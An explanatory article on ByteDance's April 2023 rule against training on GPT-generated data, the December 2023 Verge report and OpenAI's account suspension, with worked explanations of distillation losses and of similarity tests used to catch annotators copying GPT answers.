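# ByteDance's 2023 internal ban on distilling rival AI models

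## Distillation, ByteDance and its Seed team

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, forbids its AI researchers to train models on the outputs of rival companies' models, a practice known as distillation. The ban became widely known in August 2026, when the US technology publication The Information reported that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had ruled out distillation at an internal meeting. A day later, Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* relayed a Chinese report that traced the policy to an April 2023 rule against GPT-generated training data. The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (2026) points out that ByteDance cannot have acted in 2023 to avoid sanctions that Washington first threatened in 2026.

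### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each token in its vocabulary and then picking one. In the most common form of distillation, the student's developers need only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. They write or collect prompts, such as questions, programming tasks and math problems, and send them to the teacher through its API, the interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model and receive its answers. They store the answers, along with the reasoning trace (the written intermediate steps before the final answer) if the teacher shows one, and usually discard answers that fail some check. Then they train the student to predict each stored answer, token by token, from the prompt.

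*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) sets out this method for machine translation: train a teacher model, have it translate the whole training set, then train a student model on the translations. The last step is ordinary training on machine-written text. A lab that uses a rival's model as the teacher skips the first step, which is normally the expensive one. The lab also doesn't need correct answers of its own, which is why *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, treats the method as a way to make extra training data.

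Training works by reducing a number called the loss. Here the loss is the negative log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_S(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and $P_S$ is the student's probability for each token given everything before it. *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (2023) gives the same formula for ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples.

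Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the teacher answers with two tokens, "Canberra" and a full stop. The student gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 (it prefers "Sydney", at 0.60) and then gives the full stop 0.90. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.20 + 0.11 = 1.31. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's tokens more likely. Once the two probabilities have risen to 0.70 and 0.95, the loss is 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41. The student now answers correctly, and nobody at its lab had to supply the answer.

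Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name, and their version takes more from the teacher than its answer. They trained the student to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities, wrong answers included, because the wrong answers show how the teacher generalises. An image classifier will seldom mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times likelier to do that than to mistake the car for a carrot. For a single token the loss becomes

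$$L = -\sum_{v} P_T(v) \log P_S(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $P_T$ is the teacher's probability.

In the Canberra example, suppose the teacher's probabilities for the first token are 0.90 for Canberra, 0.08 for Sydney and 0.02 for Melbourne, and the student's are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The loss on that token is now 1.17, close to the 1.20 above. But training on the one-word answer pushes the student's probability for Canberra towards 1 and all others towards 0, whereas training on the teacher's probabilities pushes the student towards 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so it also learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

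A confident teacher gives wrong answers such tiny probabilities that they barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the raw scores $z_i$ by a "temperature" $T$ before turning them into probabilities, in teacher and student alike:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. It softened the large teacher network's probabilities with a temperature of 20, which shrinks odds of a million to one to about two to one. A small network trained without the teacher made 146 errors on the test set, and the teacher made 67. The small network made 74 when it also had to match the teacher's softened probabilities. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the student's training images. After its bias against that digit was corrected, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in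 the test, having learned what a 3 looks like from the probability the teacher gave to 3 on images of other digits.

An API rarely allows this. Commercial services return text, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, and matching the lists directly also requires both models to split text into the same tokens. A lab can make up for part of the loss by collecting many answers. If it asked the teacher the Canberra question a thousand times and the teacher sampled its answers from its own probabilities, about 80 answers would say Sydney. Training on all thousand would bring the student to roughly the same place as training on the full list, but more slowly and at greater cost.

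### Four uses of a rival's outputs

Copying a rival model's answers into the training set is the obvious way to use it, but there are others, and a rule that bans one use can still allow another.

1. Bulk training text. The lab generates answers in great quantity and trains on them with the loss given above. The quantities can be very large: Zhu Wenjia, a head of post-training at ByteDance (the stage that follows a model's initial training on raw text), has spoken of the effect of adding several trillion tokens of distilled data at that stage, according to Wang Nai (王耐, 2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*. Such text can also arrive uninvited, since a lab that crawls the web collects whatever AI-written pages it finds there.

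2. Annotated answers. Annotators are the people who write or label the example answers on which a model learns to respond. One of them may paste the question into ChatGPT and hand in the result, or the lab may have GPT do the labelling openly. The volume is far smaller than with bulk text, though these examples do a lot to set how the finished model answers. The lab may also not know. ByteDance went looking for annotators who had privately used GPT, Pekingnology writes.

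3. Scores that steer training. In OpenAI's account of how it trained ChatGPT, human trainers ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then adjusted the chatbot towards higher scores. If a rival's model does the ranking instead of people, its preferences shape the student even though the student never trains on a sentence the rival wrote.

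4. A yardstick in evaluation. The lab runs the rival on the same test questions as its own model, or asks the rival to grade its own model's answers, and reads off the result. No parameter changes. Engineers may still decide on the strength of such a test which version to keep, so the rival's influence is small rather than nil.

Training on another model's bulk text or annotated answers is distillation by any definition. Training on its scores also counts if distillation means training on another model's outputs, but it is debatable whether a rule about generated text in the training data covers scores. Using another model only for evaluation is not distillation.

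### Whose model is the teacher

Hinton and colleagues at Google trained both of their models themselves. They wanted a small model that was cheap to run and kept most of what a large one had learned. Hu Zhe's column 胡说成理 (2026), in *反蒸馏*, describes self-distillation, in which a company's own model is the teacher, as daily practice at every leading lab and outside the controversy. It happens on a huge scale. Zhu cited an industry guess that the leading US labs pretrain on close to 200 trillion tokens, perhaps half or more of them synthetic, meaning written by models.

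ByteDance's policy allows Seed, its AI research team, to distill the company's own models but not a competitor's, according to Pekingnology. TechNode notes that the reported statement was made at a Seed meeting, and that the report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Hu thinks ByteDance is wary even of text generated by its own models. In August 2025 Seed released two versions of a base model, Seed-OSS-36B, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without, saying that such data might affect later research. This is a sign of caution about synthetic data, but Hu concedes that it doesn't show ByteDance avoids using it.

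The risk of distilling a rival's model depends a good deal on whether the teacher is closed or open-weight. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, only through its owner's service. The owner sets the terms, sees the requests and can shut the account. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A lab can run it on its own servers, where the developer sees nothing and only the licence terms apply. The lab can also read the full probabilities at every step, so it can use Hinton's original method again. Someone worried only about American accusations would have little reason to forbid using a Chinese open-weight teacher.

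Almost all of ByteDance's language models are proprietary, which makes it an exception among the large Chinese AI companies, according to Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) in *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力*, a summary of The Information's article.

### ByteDance, Seed and Zhang Yiming

ByteDance became known for the recommendation algorithms that choose what each user sees next in its news and video apps. Its main AI product is Doubao, a chatbot for the Chinese market. The Next Web reports that Doubao had 345 million monthly users by March 2026, compared with 166 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 127 million for DeepSeek. With that many users, ByteDance has some room to accept a weaker model for a while, whereas a start-up that depends on its benchmark results may not.

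Seed builds the models behind Doubao, and its models serve more than 50 applications. The team says it was founded in 2023, aims to find new approaches to general intelligence, and has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States (ByteDance Seed, 2025). In 2023 "Project Seed" was also the codename of ByteDance's language-model project, and early accounts of the company's dealings with OpenAI use the name to mean that project.

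Seed is somewhat separate from the rest of ByteDance. In early 2025 it added a long-term research unit, Seed Edge, and exempted it from performance reviews. Seed's staff receive their own "Doubao shares" as an incentive, and its head reports directly to top management, according to Deng Yongyi and Zhang Yuxin (邓 and 张, 2026) in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*. A decision about how Seed trains its models can therefore go straight to the top of the company.

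Liang Rubo, a co-founder, formally leads ByteDance as chief executive, a post Zhang Yiming gave up in 2021. Zhang has still followed the AI work closely. He sits in on Seed's core technical reviews and stays up late reading OpenAI's papers, according to a South China Morning Post report that Bianews (鞭牛士) repeats in *张一鸣：字节不会依赖人工智能蒸馏技术* (2026). But he seldom spoke at Seed's meetings before the summer of 2026, so his influence over earlier decisions is harder to document than his interest in them.

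### OpenAI's clause on competing models

ByteDance's engineers were using GPT through OpenAI's API in 2023. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), dated 14 March and in force that April, forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". It also assigned OpenAI's rights in the output to customers, who could sell or publish it if they followed the terms. A company could therefore publish a book that GPT had written for it, but not train a competing chatbot on the text.

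OpenAI's *Business Terms* for API customers repeat the prohibition with two exceptions. Customers may train models that sort or classify data, as long as they keep those models to themselves, and they may fine-tune the models OpenAI offers for that purpose. OpenAI's later *Services Agreement* retains the ban, subject to a "Permitted Exception".

The key word in the clause is "develop", which is broader than "train". A lab building a general chatbot to rival ChatGPT would break the clause by using GPT's answers as bulk text or annotation, or by using GPT's scores to guide training. It is less clear whether comparing test results counts as development, and the 2023 terms don't define the word. A lab could therefore follow an internal rule that only keeps GPT-generated text out of the training data and still breach the contract. OpenAI ordinarily has to give a customer 30 days' notice before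 ending the agreement, but it can do so immediately after a material breach of the section that contains this clause.

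## The April 2023 rule against GPT-generated training data

In April 2023 ByteDance told the engineers building its language models to keep GPT-generated data out of the training sets. The company has not published the text of the rule. The details come from its statements to journalists in December 2023, when it was responding to The Verge's *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI's tech to build a competitor* (2023) and OpenAI had just suspended its account. ByteDance therefore had good reason to make its rules sound early and strict. Several outlets carried the statements, but the April date always comes from ByteDance. Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023), for instance, attributes it to the company.

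ByteDance's fullest statement is a list of four points it gave to Machine Heart, a Chinese AI publication, on 17 December. An English repost of the article is roughly translated, so its exact wording isn't very reliable. ByteDance's English statement, quoted in AI Business' *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI’s API to Build Rival Models*, is shorter, but its wording is more reliable.

### From experiments to a rule

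ByteDance's technical team began exploring large language models at the start of 2023. The company said some engineers used GPT's API in research on a smaller model, which they tested but never planned to launch, and which nobody outside ByteDance used. It didn't explain what the engineers did with GPT's answers. They probably trained the smaller model on some of them, since ByteDance would have had little need for a rule about training data if engineers had only read the output.

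In April ByteDance introduced a check on how its staff called the GPT API, and it said the experiments then stopped. *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance*, a South China Morning Post report by Jiang, describes a protocol for complying with OpenAI's terms. ByteDance gave no technical details, but every API request carries credentials that identify the customer's account, so a company can log which team sends what and refuse access to anyone without an approved purpose. ByteDance did most of its GPT work through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to TechNode (2023), so it could monitor most of that work in one place.

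In the second April measure, the model team required engineers to leave GPT-generated data out of the training sets for ByteDance's own models. Checking API calls was not enough to prevent such training, because an engineer with a good reason to call GPT, such as testing a product, could save the answers and train on them a month later. ByteDance told CNN that it had announced the rule internally and had trained its engineers in GPT's terms of service (He, *TikTok parent ByteDance says it's using OpenAI technology*). The terms needed some explaining, since an engineer who had read only that customers received the rights to GPT's output could easily have thought that training was allowed.

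In December 2023, a ByteDance spokesperson also told The Verge that the company had used GPT-generated data for annotation early in Project Seed and had removed it from the training data around the middle of 2023, two or three months after the April rule. The rule may have applied only to new data, and the team then needed time to find and delete what was already there. Or GPT's answers may have kept coming in after April. ByteDance's statements are compatible with either explanation. They do show that GPT's answers had reached the training data of the company's main language-model project, whereas the only past use described in the four points is the experiment on a small model.

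### The September review

ByteDance said it carried out another round of internal checks in September 2023. For example, it said it had sampled data in batches and tested how similar they were to GPT's output, to stop annotators from using GPT privately.

The April check on API calls could not have caught those annotators, because someone using ChatGPT in a browser on a personal account sends nothing through ByteDance's API account. The company receives only the finished answer, so any sign of copying has to be in the text.

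In its statements, ByteDance does not disclose how it measures similarity, how large its samples are or what the result was. The basic method is to take some of the questions its annotators have answered, put them to GPT, and compare each annotator's answer with GPT's. One way to compare them is to count the short runs of words they share.

Suppose the question is why leaves change colour in autumn, and GPT answers: "Leaves change colour in autumn because trees stop producing chlorophyll, which reveals yellow and orange pigments." The sentence has 16 words and therefore 14 runs of three consecutive words, starting with "leaves change colour" and "change colour in". Three annotators hand in these answers:

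| Annotator | Answer | Three-word runs that also occur in GPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from GPT and changed one word | Leaves change colour in autumn because trees stop making chlorophyll, which reveals yellow and orange pigments. | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Copied from GPT and reworded | In autumn, trees no longer produce chlorophyll, so leaves turn colour as yellow and orange pigments show through. | 2 of 16 (13%) |
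| Wrote the answer unaided | Trees stop making chlorophyll when the days get short, so the green fades and the yellow underneath shows. | 0 of 16 (0%) |

If ByteDance flagged every answer above 50%, it would catch only the first annotator. Lowering the threshold to 10% would catch both, but could also flag an honest annotator who happened to write "yellow and orange pigments".

A test can compare meanings instead of words. A language model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

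$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The reworded copy would now score high, but the honest answer would also score fairly high because it gives the same explanation of the same fact. Comparing meanings therefore catches paraphrases that comparing words would miss, but it also casts suspicion on people who simply got the answer right.

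Neither method works on short answers. Everyone who knows the capital of Australia will write "Canberra", so a perfect match with GPT's answer is not evidence that GPT wrote it. The same is true of conventional text, such as a polite refusal, the standard code for sorting a list, or the steps for resetting a password, because people still use the phrasings GPT learned from them.

GPT's wording also varies between requests. An annotator may have copied an answer in March that GPT would phrase differently in September, particularly if OpenAI updated the model in between. A tester can ask GPT the same question several times and keep the highest score, which catches more copies but also makes accidental matches more likely for answers annotators wrote themselves.

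A single answer proves little, so it makes more sense to look at many answers from the same person. If most annotators have about 3 in 100 answers score above the threshold and one has 40 in 100, that annotator has probably been using GPT. The comparison works only if most of the others aren't using it. If nearly all of them are, nobody stands out, and the company needs answers that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, or wrote under supervision, to know what an ordinary score is.

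The size of the sample matters too. If a share $p$ of a batch is copied, a random sample of $n$ answers contains at least one copy with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 2% of the answers are copied, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one copy, and a sample of 200 has a 98% chance. If the test recognises only half of the copies, the chance of finding one in a sample of 50 falls to 39%. A review like ByteDance's could therefore have found wholesale copying quite easily and still have missed an annotator who occasionally used GPT and reworded the results. Without the sample sizes or the findings, we can't tell how much GPT text was left in ByteDance's data after September.

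Accounts also differ on what ByteDance sampled. Machine Heart reports that it tested the models' training data, while AI Business reports that it compared labelled data with OpenAI's results. These could be the same data, since annotators' answers are labelled data used in training. But Pekingnology, in its 2026 summary of a report by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, writes that ByteDance sampled its models' outputs and compared them with GPT's responses.

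That would be a different test. Sampling the training data can trace a suspicious answer to the annotator who submitted it. Sampling a finished model's outputs can show that the model writes like GPT, but not why. The cause might be annotators, or ChatGPT conversations that the company had crawled from the web. In all three accounts, the purpose was to catch annotators, which fits sampling the training data much better. The 2023 versions are also closer to the event and come directly from the company, so they are more likely to be right. ByteDance may have run both tests.

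Pekingnology's summary also adds little independent support for the rest of the story. Luo relied on anonymous people familiar with ByteDance's deliberations, but the 2023 part of the account may well come from the company's December statement. It follows that statement almost point by point, covering a smaller model, the April check on API use, the model team's requirement, and a later review with a similarity test.

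### What the rule left alone

As ByteDance described it, the rule applied only to GPT models. An engineer who trained a model on answers from Anthropic's Claude or an open-weight model in the summer of 2023 would not have broken it. ByteDance did not extend the ban to open-weight rivals until its 2026 policy. It is therefore too broad to say that ByteDance banned distillation in 2023, though GPT was the model most developers would have wanted to distill at the time.

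The rule clearly covered training text generated in bulk with GPT. Taken literally, it also covered GPT text that ByteDance had unintentionally collected from the web. ByteDance described two checks, but the API check covered the company's own requests and the similarity test was meant to catch annotators. GPT-written pages from a web crawl could therefore have passed both.

The rule covered annotated answers too, and they were the stated target of the September review.

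Only ByteDance has the rule's exact wording, so it is unclear whether engineers could train on GPT's scores. AI Business reported that the rule concerned "text produced by GPT models", which probably would not include a score of 7 out of 10 that GPT gave to an answer from ByteDance's model. CNN and Machine Heart used the broader word "data", which would include a table of GPT's scores used to train a reward model.

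ByteDance said openly that the rule did not cover evaluation. In December 2023 its engineers were still using GPT and other companies' models "to a very limited extent" in testing, for example to compare benchmark scores. The September review presumably also used GPT, since the company needed GPT's answers to compare with its own data. ByteDance also ran GPT inside products that it sold outside China. Such products generate GPT text every day, and ByteDance would have had to rely on the rule to keep their logs out of its training data.

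The Verge reported an apparently wider order, citing internal documents its reporter saw. ByteDance told the Project Seed team to stop using GPT-generated text in "any stage of model development". The Verge dates the order to a few months before December, around the time ByteDance won approval to release Doubao. Machine Heart dates that approval to August. The order may have been a second, stricter instruction or a late restatement of the April one. Read literally, it would also have stopped engineers from using GPT's answers in evaluation, which ByteDance admitted was still going on.

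### Who set the rule

In the 2023 statements, ByteDance attributes the API check to the company and the rule on training data to its model team, and doesn't mention Zhang Yiming.

Zhu Wenjia headed that team. The Verge's article identifies Zhu as the leader of Project Seed and ByteDance's head of search at the time, reporting to Yang Zhenyuan, the company's top engineering leader. A requirement from the model team would normally have come from Zhu or had Zhu's approval. It also looks like an instruction the team could issue without asking the founder, because it was about complying with a supplier's contract and came with training on that contract. Zhang could still have been behind it. The same article says that Zhang kept "close tabs" on the project, though it does not connect Zhang with any decision about training data.

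Accounts of the 2023 rule first mentioned Zhang in August 2026. The Next Web reported that Zhang personally barred ByteDance's researchers from distilling rival models in 2023. Pekingnology treated the rule as a sign of how long Zhang has opposed distillation, but said the model team issued it.

The closest thing to testimony about an early decision by Zhang is a quotation in *赌注十万亿*, an article by Gao Yunyi (高允毅, 2026) for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. An executive at a large Chinese technology company told Gao that ByteDance distilled at first, until Zhang examined the practice closely and chose the longer route. Gao does not name the executive or the company, or date the quotation. If the executive worked for a competitor, this is industry gossip. Even if it's accurate, Zhang could have changed course in 2023 or in 2025.

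Hu's column, also from August 2026, is hard to reconcile with an early decision. It presents the ban as Zhang's first major technical judgement, reached after nearly two years of intensive AI study. That would put the start of his study in the second half of 2024, well over a year after the April 2023 rule. Hu could be right about the 2026 policy, and the column could still have no bearing on the 2023 rule. A model team could easily have adopted the first ban to comply with OpenAI's terms, and Zhang could separately have arrived at an overlapping one later because he objected to distillation on principle.

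Zhu probably knows how ByteDance reached the decision but has said little about it in public. According to 王, Zhu said in a December 2026 speech that the company had decided against distilling after internal discussion, but did not say when the discussion took place or who made the final decision. That same week, 邓 and 张 said there was still little public information about how the company had decided.

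## The December 2023 reports on ByteDance's use of OpenAI's API

ByteDance disclosed its GPT rules only after a reporter had obtained documents suggesting that its engineers had done what the rules forbade. Alex Heath published *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI's tech to build a competitor* in his Command Line newsletter for The Verge on Friday 15 December 2023. By that evening OpenAI had suspended ByteDance's account. A ByteDance spokeswoman responded in the article, and the company gave other outlets a longer statement that Sunday. The two responses are hard to reconcile with each other or with Heath's reporting.

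### What Heath found

Heath had seen internal documents and conversations on Lark, ByteDance's workplace messaging app, and had spoken to someone with first-hand knowledge of the project. Later coverage, such as The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*, relies on Heath for what happened inside the company, so it doesn't independently confirm the claims. Heath's report is still a fairly good source, since it draws on documents that ByteDance didn't call fake in any of its reported replies.

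The central claim was that Project Seed had relied on OpenAI's API "during nearly every phase of development", both to train the model and to evaluate it. Heath doesn't say whether GPT supplied bulk text, annotated answers or scores, uses that would differ greatly in scale.

Project Seed's staff also regularly hit the maximum allowance for API access. Heath offers this as a sign of how rampant the misuse was, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because providers normally cap how many tokens an account can send and receive per minute. If the cap were 100,000 tokens and a question with its answer took 500, the team could get 200 answers a minute, or 288,000 in a day of continuous use. An engineer generating training data would hit that cap all the time, but an engineer who sent GPT a benchmark of 10,000 questions at once would hit it too, since the benchmark would take 50 minutes to finish.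 If the allowance was a monthly budget instead, regularly exhausting it would be better evidence of heavy total use, but Heath doesn't specify which kind it was.

The Lark conversations are more damaging. In them, Heath saw employees discussing how to "whitewash" the evidence through "data desensitization". According to Heath, the purpose was to hide where the data came from, which would presumably mean deleting answers in which the chatbot names OpenAI as its maker, along with stock phrases that readers associate with ChatGPT. Desensitization usually means masking personal or commercially sensitive information, according to AI Business. A Chinese company might do that innocently before sending data to an American service, but the word "whitewash" is hard to reconcile with that meaning. However, Heath quotes only these few words and doesn't say when the employees wrote them or how senior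 they were.

According to Heath, the use of GPT was more brazen early in the project. After ByteDance ordered the team to stop using GPT's text at any stage of development, some use continued, including to test the model behind Doubao. Heath's source said of the company, "they really just don't want to get caught".

ByteDance had set the team a demanding schedule, according to The Decoder: match GPT-3.5 by the end of 2023 and GPT-4 by the middle of 2024, with a model that then had about 200 billion parameters. These targets gave engineers a reason to train on GPT's answers, since that is the quickest way to make a model answer like GPT. They also gave engineers a reason to keep calling GPT after any ban on training on its answers, because published benchmark scores allow only some of the comparison and the team would have to run GPT for the rest.

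Smaller companies were doing the same thing. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, told Heath that many start-ups were taking the risk because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had yet made an example of anyone. Everyone Heath interviewed nevertheless thought the practice very unusual for a company with ByteDance's money. At Google, a researcher had resigned earlier in 2023 because colleagues were trying to use ChatGPT conversations, which came from a website where people had uploaded them and not from OpenAI's API.

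### The replies from ByteDance, Microsoft and OpenAI

Heath sent ByteDance a detailed list of the article's facts. Jodi Seth, the company's spokeswoman, conceded that ByteDance had used GPT for annotation early on and said the data had been removed in the middle of the year. She also said that Microsoft had licensed ByteDance to use the GPT APIs, that ByteDance used GPT in products outside China, and that ByteDance's own model powered Doubao.

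None of these additions rebuts Heath's claim that GPT had helped to train the model behind Doubao. According to Heath, Microsoft's terms had the same ban on building competing models as OpenAI's, so a licence to use GPT didn't include permission to train competing models on its output. Heath also hadn't claimed that GPT was secretly answering Doubao's users.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that customers apply for access to Azure's OpenAI service and need Microsoft's approval, and that the company has ways to detect misuse and cut off customers who break its code of conduct. He didn't say whether ByteDance had broken it.

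OpenAI spokesman Niko Felix said that ByteDance's use of the API had been "minimal" but that OpenAI had suspended the account while it investigated. He said OpenAI would ask ByteDance to make changes or would terminate the account if it found that the use broke its policies. OpenAI acted within hours of a press report, and Felix did not indicate that the company had noticed anything on its own.

On 17 December, ByteDance told the South China Morning Post that its work complied with OpenAI's terms, Jiang reported. In the same statement, ByteDance said that a small group of engineers had worked on an experimental model and had stopped in April. Machine Heart adds that ByteDance was in contact with OpenAI to clear up any misunderstanding and would conduct another comprehensive review in the next few days.

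ByteDance had a respectable argument for the experimental model, because OpenAI's terms forbade only competing models and a small model that nobody outside the company used arguably didn't compete with anyone. Annotation for Project Seed is much harder to defend, because that project produced Doubao. ByteDance might have argued that Doubao didn't compete with ChatGPT either, since OpenAI didn't offer its services in China and both Seth and the later statement stressed that Doubao was available only there. But Heath found that people outside China could apparently use Doubao too, and the team was also developing a chatbot platform for business customers. Even if the argument had protected ByteDance from a charge of breaking the contract, the annotation would still have been inconsistent with the company's own April rule, which made no exception for models sold in China.

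### How "minimal" use could reach the limit

Hu points to a contradiction between Heath's report that staff kept hitting their limit and OpenAI's statement that the use was minimal. Heath and OpenAI were probably talking about different accounts. ByteDance did most of its GPT work through Microsoft's Azure, as Heath repeated that evening in The Verge's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's account* (2023). If Felix's phrase "our API" meant only the service OpenAI ran itself, ByteDance could have used that service very little while its engineers hit their limit on Azure.

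"Minimal" is also relative. A consumer app with a million daily users, each using 2,000 tokens, would use 2 billion tokens a day. Stanford's Alpaca, an early chatbot that Hu mentions, was trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. At 500 tokens each, those examples would total 26 million tokens, a little over 1% of the app's daily use. A provider looking at its bills could fairly call that amount minimal, but it would still be enough to train a model.

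The suspension therefore had little effect on ByteDance's access. Heath asked Microsoft whether it would suspend ByteDance too, and later reports show that ByteDance kept buying from Microsoft. OODA Loop's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Quietly Launched 4 Generative AI Apps* says that early in 2024 Forbes found four new ByteDance apps for users outside China that ran on GPT under an Azure licence, and that Seth confirmed this. As of March 2024, TikTok was paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI's models, close to a quarter of Microsoft's revenue from selling them, according to figures from The Information cited by the data-centre trade publication DCD.

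People familiar with the business told Ford and Hawkins, for *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, that by June 2026 ByteDance had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer for years, mostly for OpenAI's models. They also said that much of the Chinese companies' spending supports their expansion abroad, which agrees with Seth's remark about products outside China. ByteDance's reported spending also means that any GPT calls for training would have been a small part of a very large bill.

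Microsoft must have had the best record of what ByteDance bought, but it has never published any of it. Even that record might not have shown what ByteDance did with the outputs, because a request for a model answer to a history question looks the same whether the answer goes to a user or into a training set. Ford and Hawkins write that Microsoft uses automated monitoring to stop customers from building competing products but can't fully prevent them from training on what they buy.

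### The accounts compared

| Account | What ByteDance used GPT for | When it stopped | How much | Use in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath, from documents and sources | Nearly every phase of Project Seed, including training | ByteDance ordered a stop "a few months" before December | Staff regularly hit their access limit | Continued, in breach of OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms |
| Jodi Seth for ByteDance, 15 December | Annotation early in Project Seed | ByteDance removed the data around mid-2023 | No figure | No mention |
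| ByteDance's statement, 17 December | Research on a small test model | April 2023 | A small group of engineers | Continued "to a very limited extent", which ByteDance considered allowed |
| OpenAI, 15 December | No detail | No date | "Minimal" | No mention |

Heath and ByteDance largely agree on the facts only about evaluation, which both say was still going on in December. They disagree about whether the terms permitted it, and the terms are vague enough to support either view.

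On training, the difference between ByteDance's two accounts is more revealing than the difference between ByteDance's and Heath's. Seth made an admission about annotation for Project Seed, but two days later ByteDance mentioned only a small side model and a practice it had "stopped immediately" in April.

ByteDance could have stopped calling GPT in April and still removed GPT data from its training set in the middle of the year, so both of its accounts could be true. A lab usually tries out its methods on a small model before it pays to train a large one, so the small model may have been the earliest part of Project Seed. Suppose engineers had GPT annotate 50,000 examples for it in February and stopped in April. After the small model is finished, the examples stay on ByteDance's servers, along with everything the human annotators have written. The team then includes the whole collection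 in the training data for the next, larger model. Somebody notices in June and deletes the GPT examples.

ByteDance has never offered this explanation, which would reflect poorly on the company. It would mean that ByteDance kept data its new rule banned in its training set for two or three months after April. Deleting an example doesn't undo its effect on a model that has already learned from it. To remove that effect, ByteDance would have had to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the later training. That is affordable for annotated answers because they are added after the long and expensive initial training. Doubao came out in August, which left enough time to do this, but ByteDance hasn't said whether it did.

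If the reconciliation is wrong, the Sunday statement left out something important that Seth had admitted on the Friday. A company accused of cheating would naturally prefer to talk about an abandoned experiment. On the Tuesday, ByteDance answered questions from CNN's reporter, He, whose report mentions the April announcement and the continued evaluation but no past use in training.

### What became of the April rule

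One reading is that ByteDance made the rule in April and its engineers broke it. This would explain why ByteDance still had GPT data to remove in the middle of the year, why it looked for GPT text from its annotators in September, and why it had to order the team to stop several months after the team had supposedly stopped. It would also explain the talk about whitewashing, since people have more to hide once there is a rule. Hu roughly agrees, writing that the rule did not prevent what happened later.

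But the later event in Hu's column is The Verge's article, and the conduct it describes may be much older. Project Seed had existed for about a year by December 2023, so its brazen early days, the Lark conversations and the exhausted allowances could all easily date from before April. Heath doesn't date any of them. The best evidence for a breach is ByteDance's order to the team in the summer to stop using GPT's text, which it is unlikely to have given if nobody was using it. The order isn't proof, though, because companies do repeat rules that people are already following, particularly before a product launch.

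Another possibility is that ByteDance made the rule in April and took months to enforce it. The April check, the mid-2023 removal and the September test would then be successive steps against different routes into the training data. That would reconcile the dates without anyone having deliberately broken the rule. Such rules usually take time to enforce, because telling engineers about a rule doesn't remove old files or stop a contractor in another city from using ChatGPT. But gradual enforcement explains the conversations about whitewashing only if they took place before April, when ByteDance had no such rule, although OpenAI's terms already forbade the practice.

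The summer order may also have been a second, wider rule. ByteDance gave it around the time Doubao was approved in August, the month in which Fortune also places the chatbot's debut. ByteDance may have widened the ban because a company about to release a chatbot to the public has more to lose from a contract dispute than one running experiments. This reading would also explain why Heath's source regarded the later evaluation as a violation while ByteDance discussed it openly. The source may have been thinking of the wider order, and ByteDance of the narrow April rule.

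It is odd, though, that ByteDance didn't mention a second rule in December, when it was listing every precaution it had taken. A ban on using GPT's text at any stage would have been the most impressive item on the list. ByteDance may have left it out because it was still using GPT for evaluation and would have been admitting that it had broken its own order. Or it may have listed the order under another description. ByteDance said its September review also included further measures to keep its API calls within the rules, and September is "a few months" before December and close to Doubao's release. If the order was one of those measures, Heath and ByteDance were describing the same events, and Heath's documents contained the strictest wording.

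Gradual enforcement, with a stricter order in August or September, explains the most evidence with the fewest assumptions. Some people probably broke the rule as well. ByteDance wouldn't have tested its annotators' work for GPT text unless it thought some of them were using it, and that would have broken the rule even if the engineers were obeying it. The evidence doesn't establish deliberate, organised distillation after April. The dates of the Lark conversations could confirm it or rule it out, but probably only Heath and ByteDance have them.

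### OpenAI's investigation

OpenAI has published no findings, as Hu noted in August 2026, more than two and a half years after the suspension. Hu added that ByteDance hadn't explained itself further. ByteDance also doesn't appear to have released the results of the comprehensive review it promised. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI restored the account, demanded changes or closed it for good.

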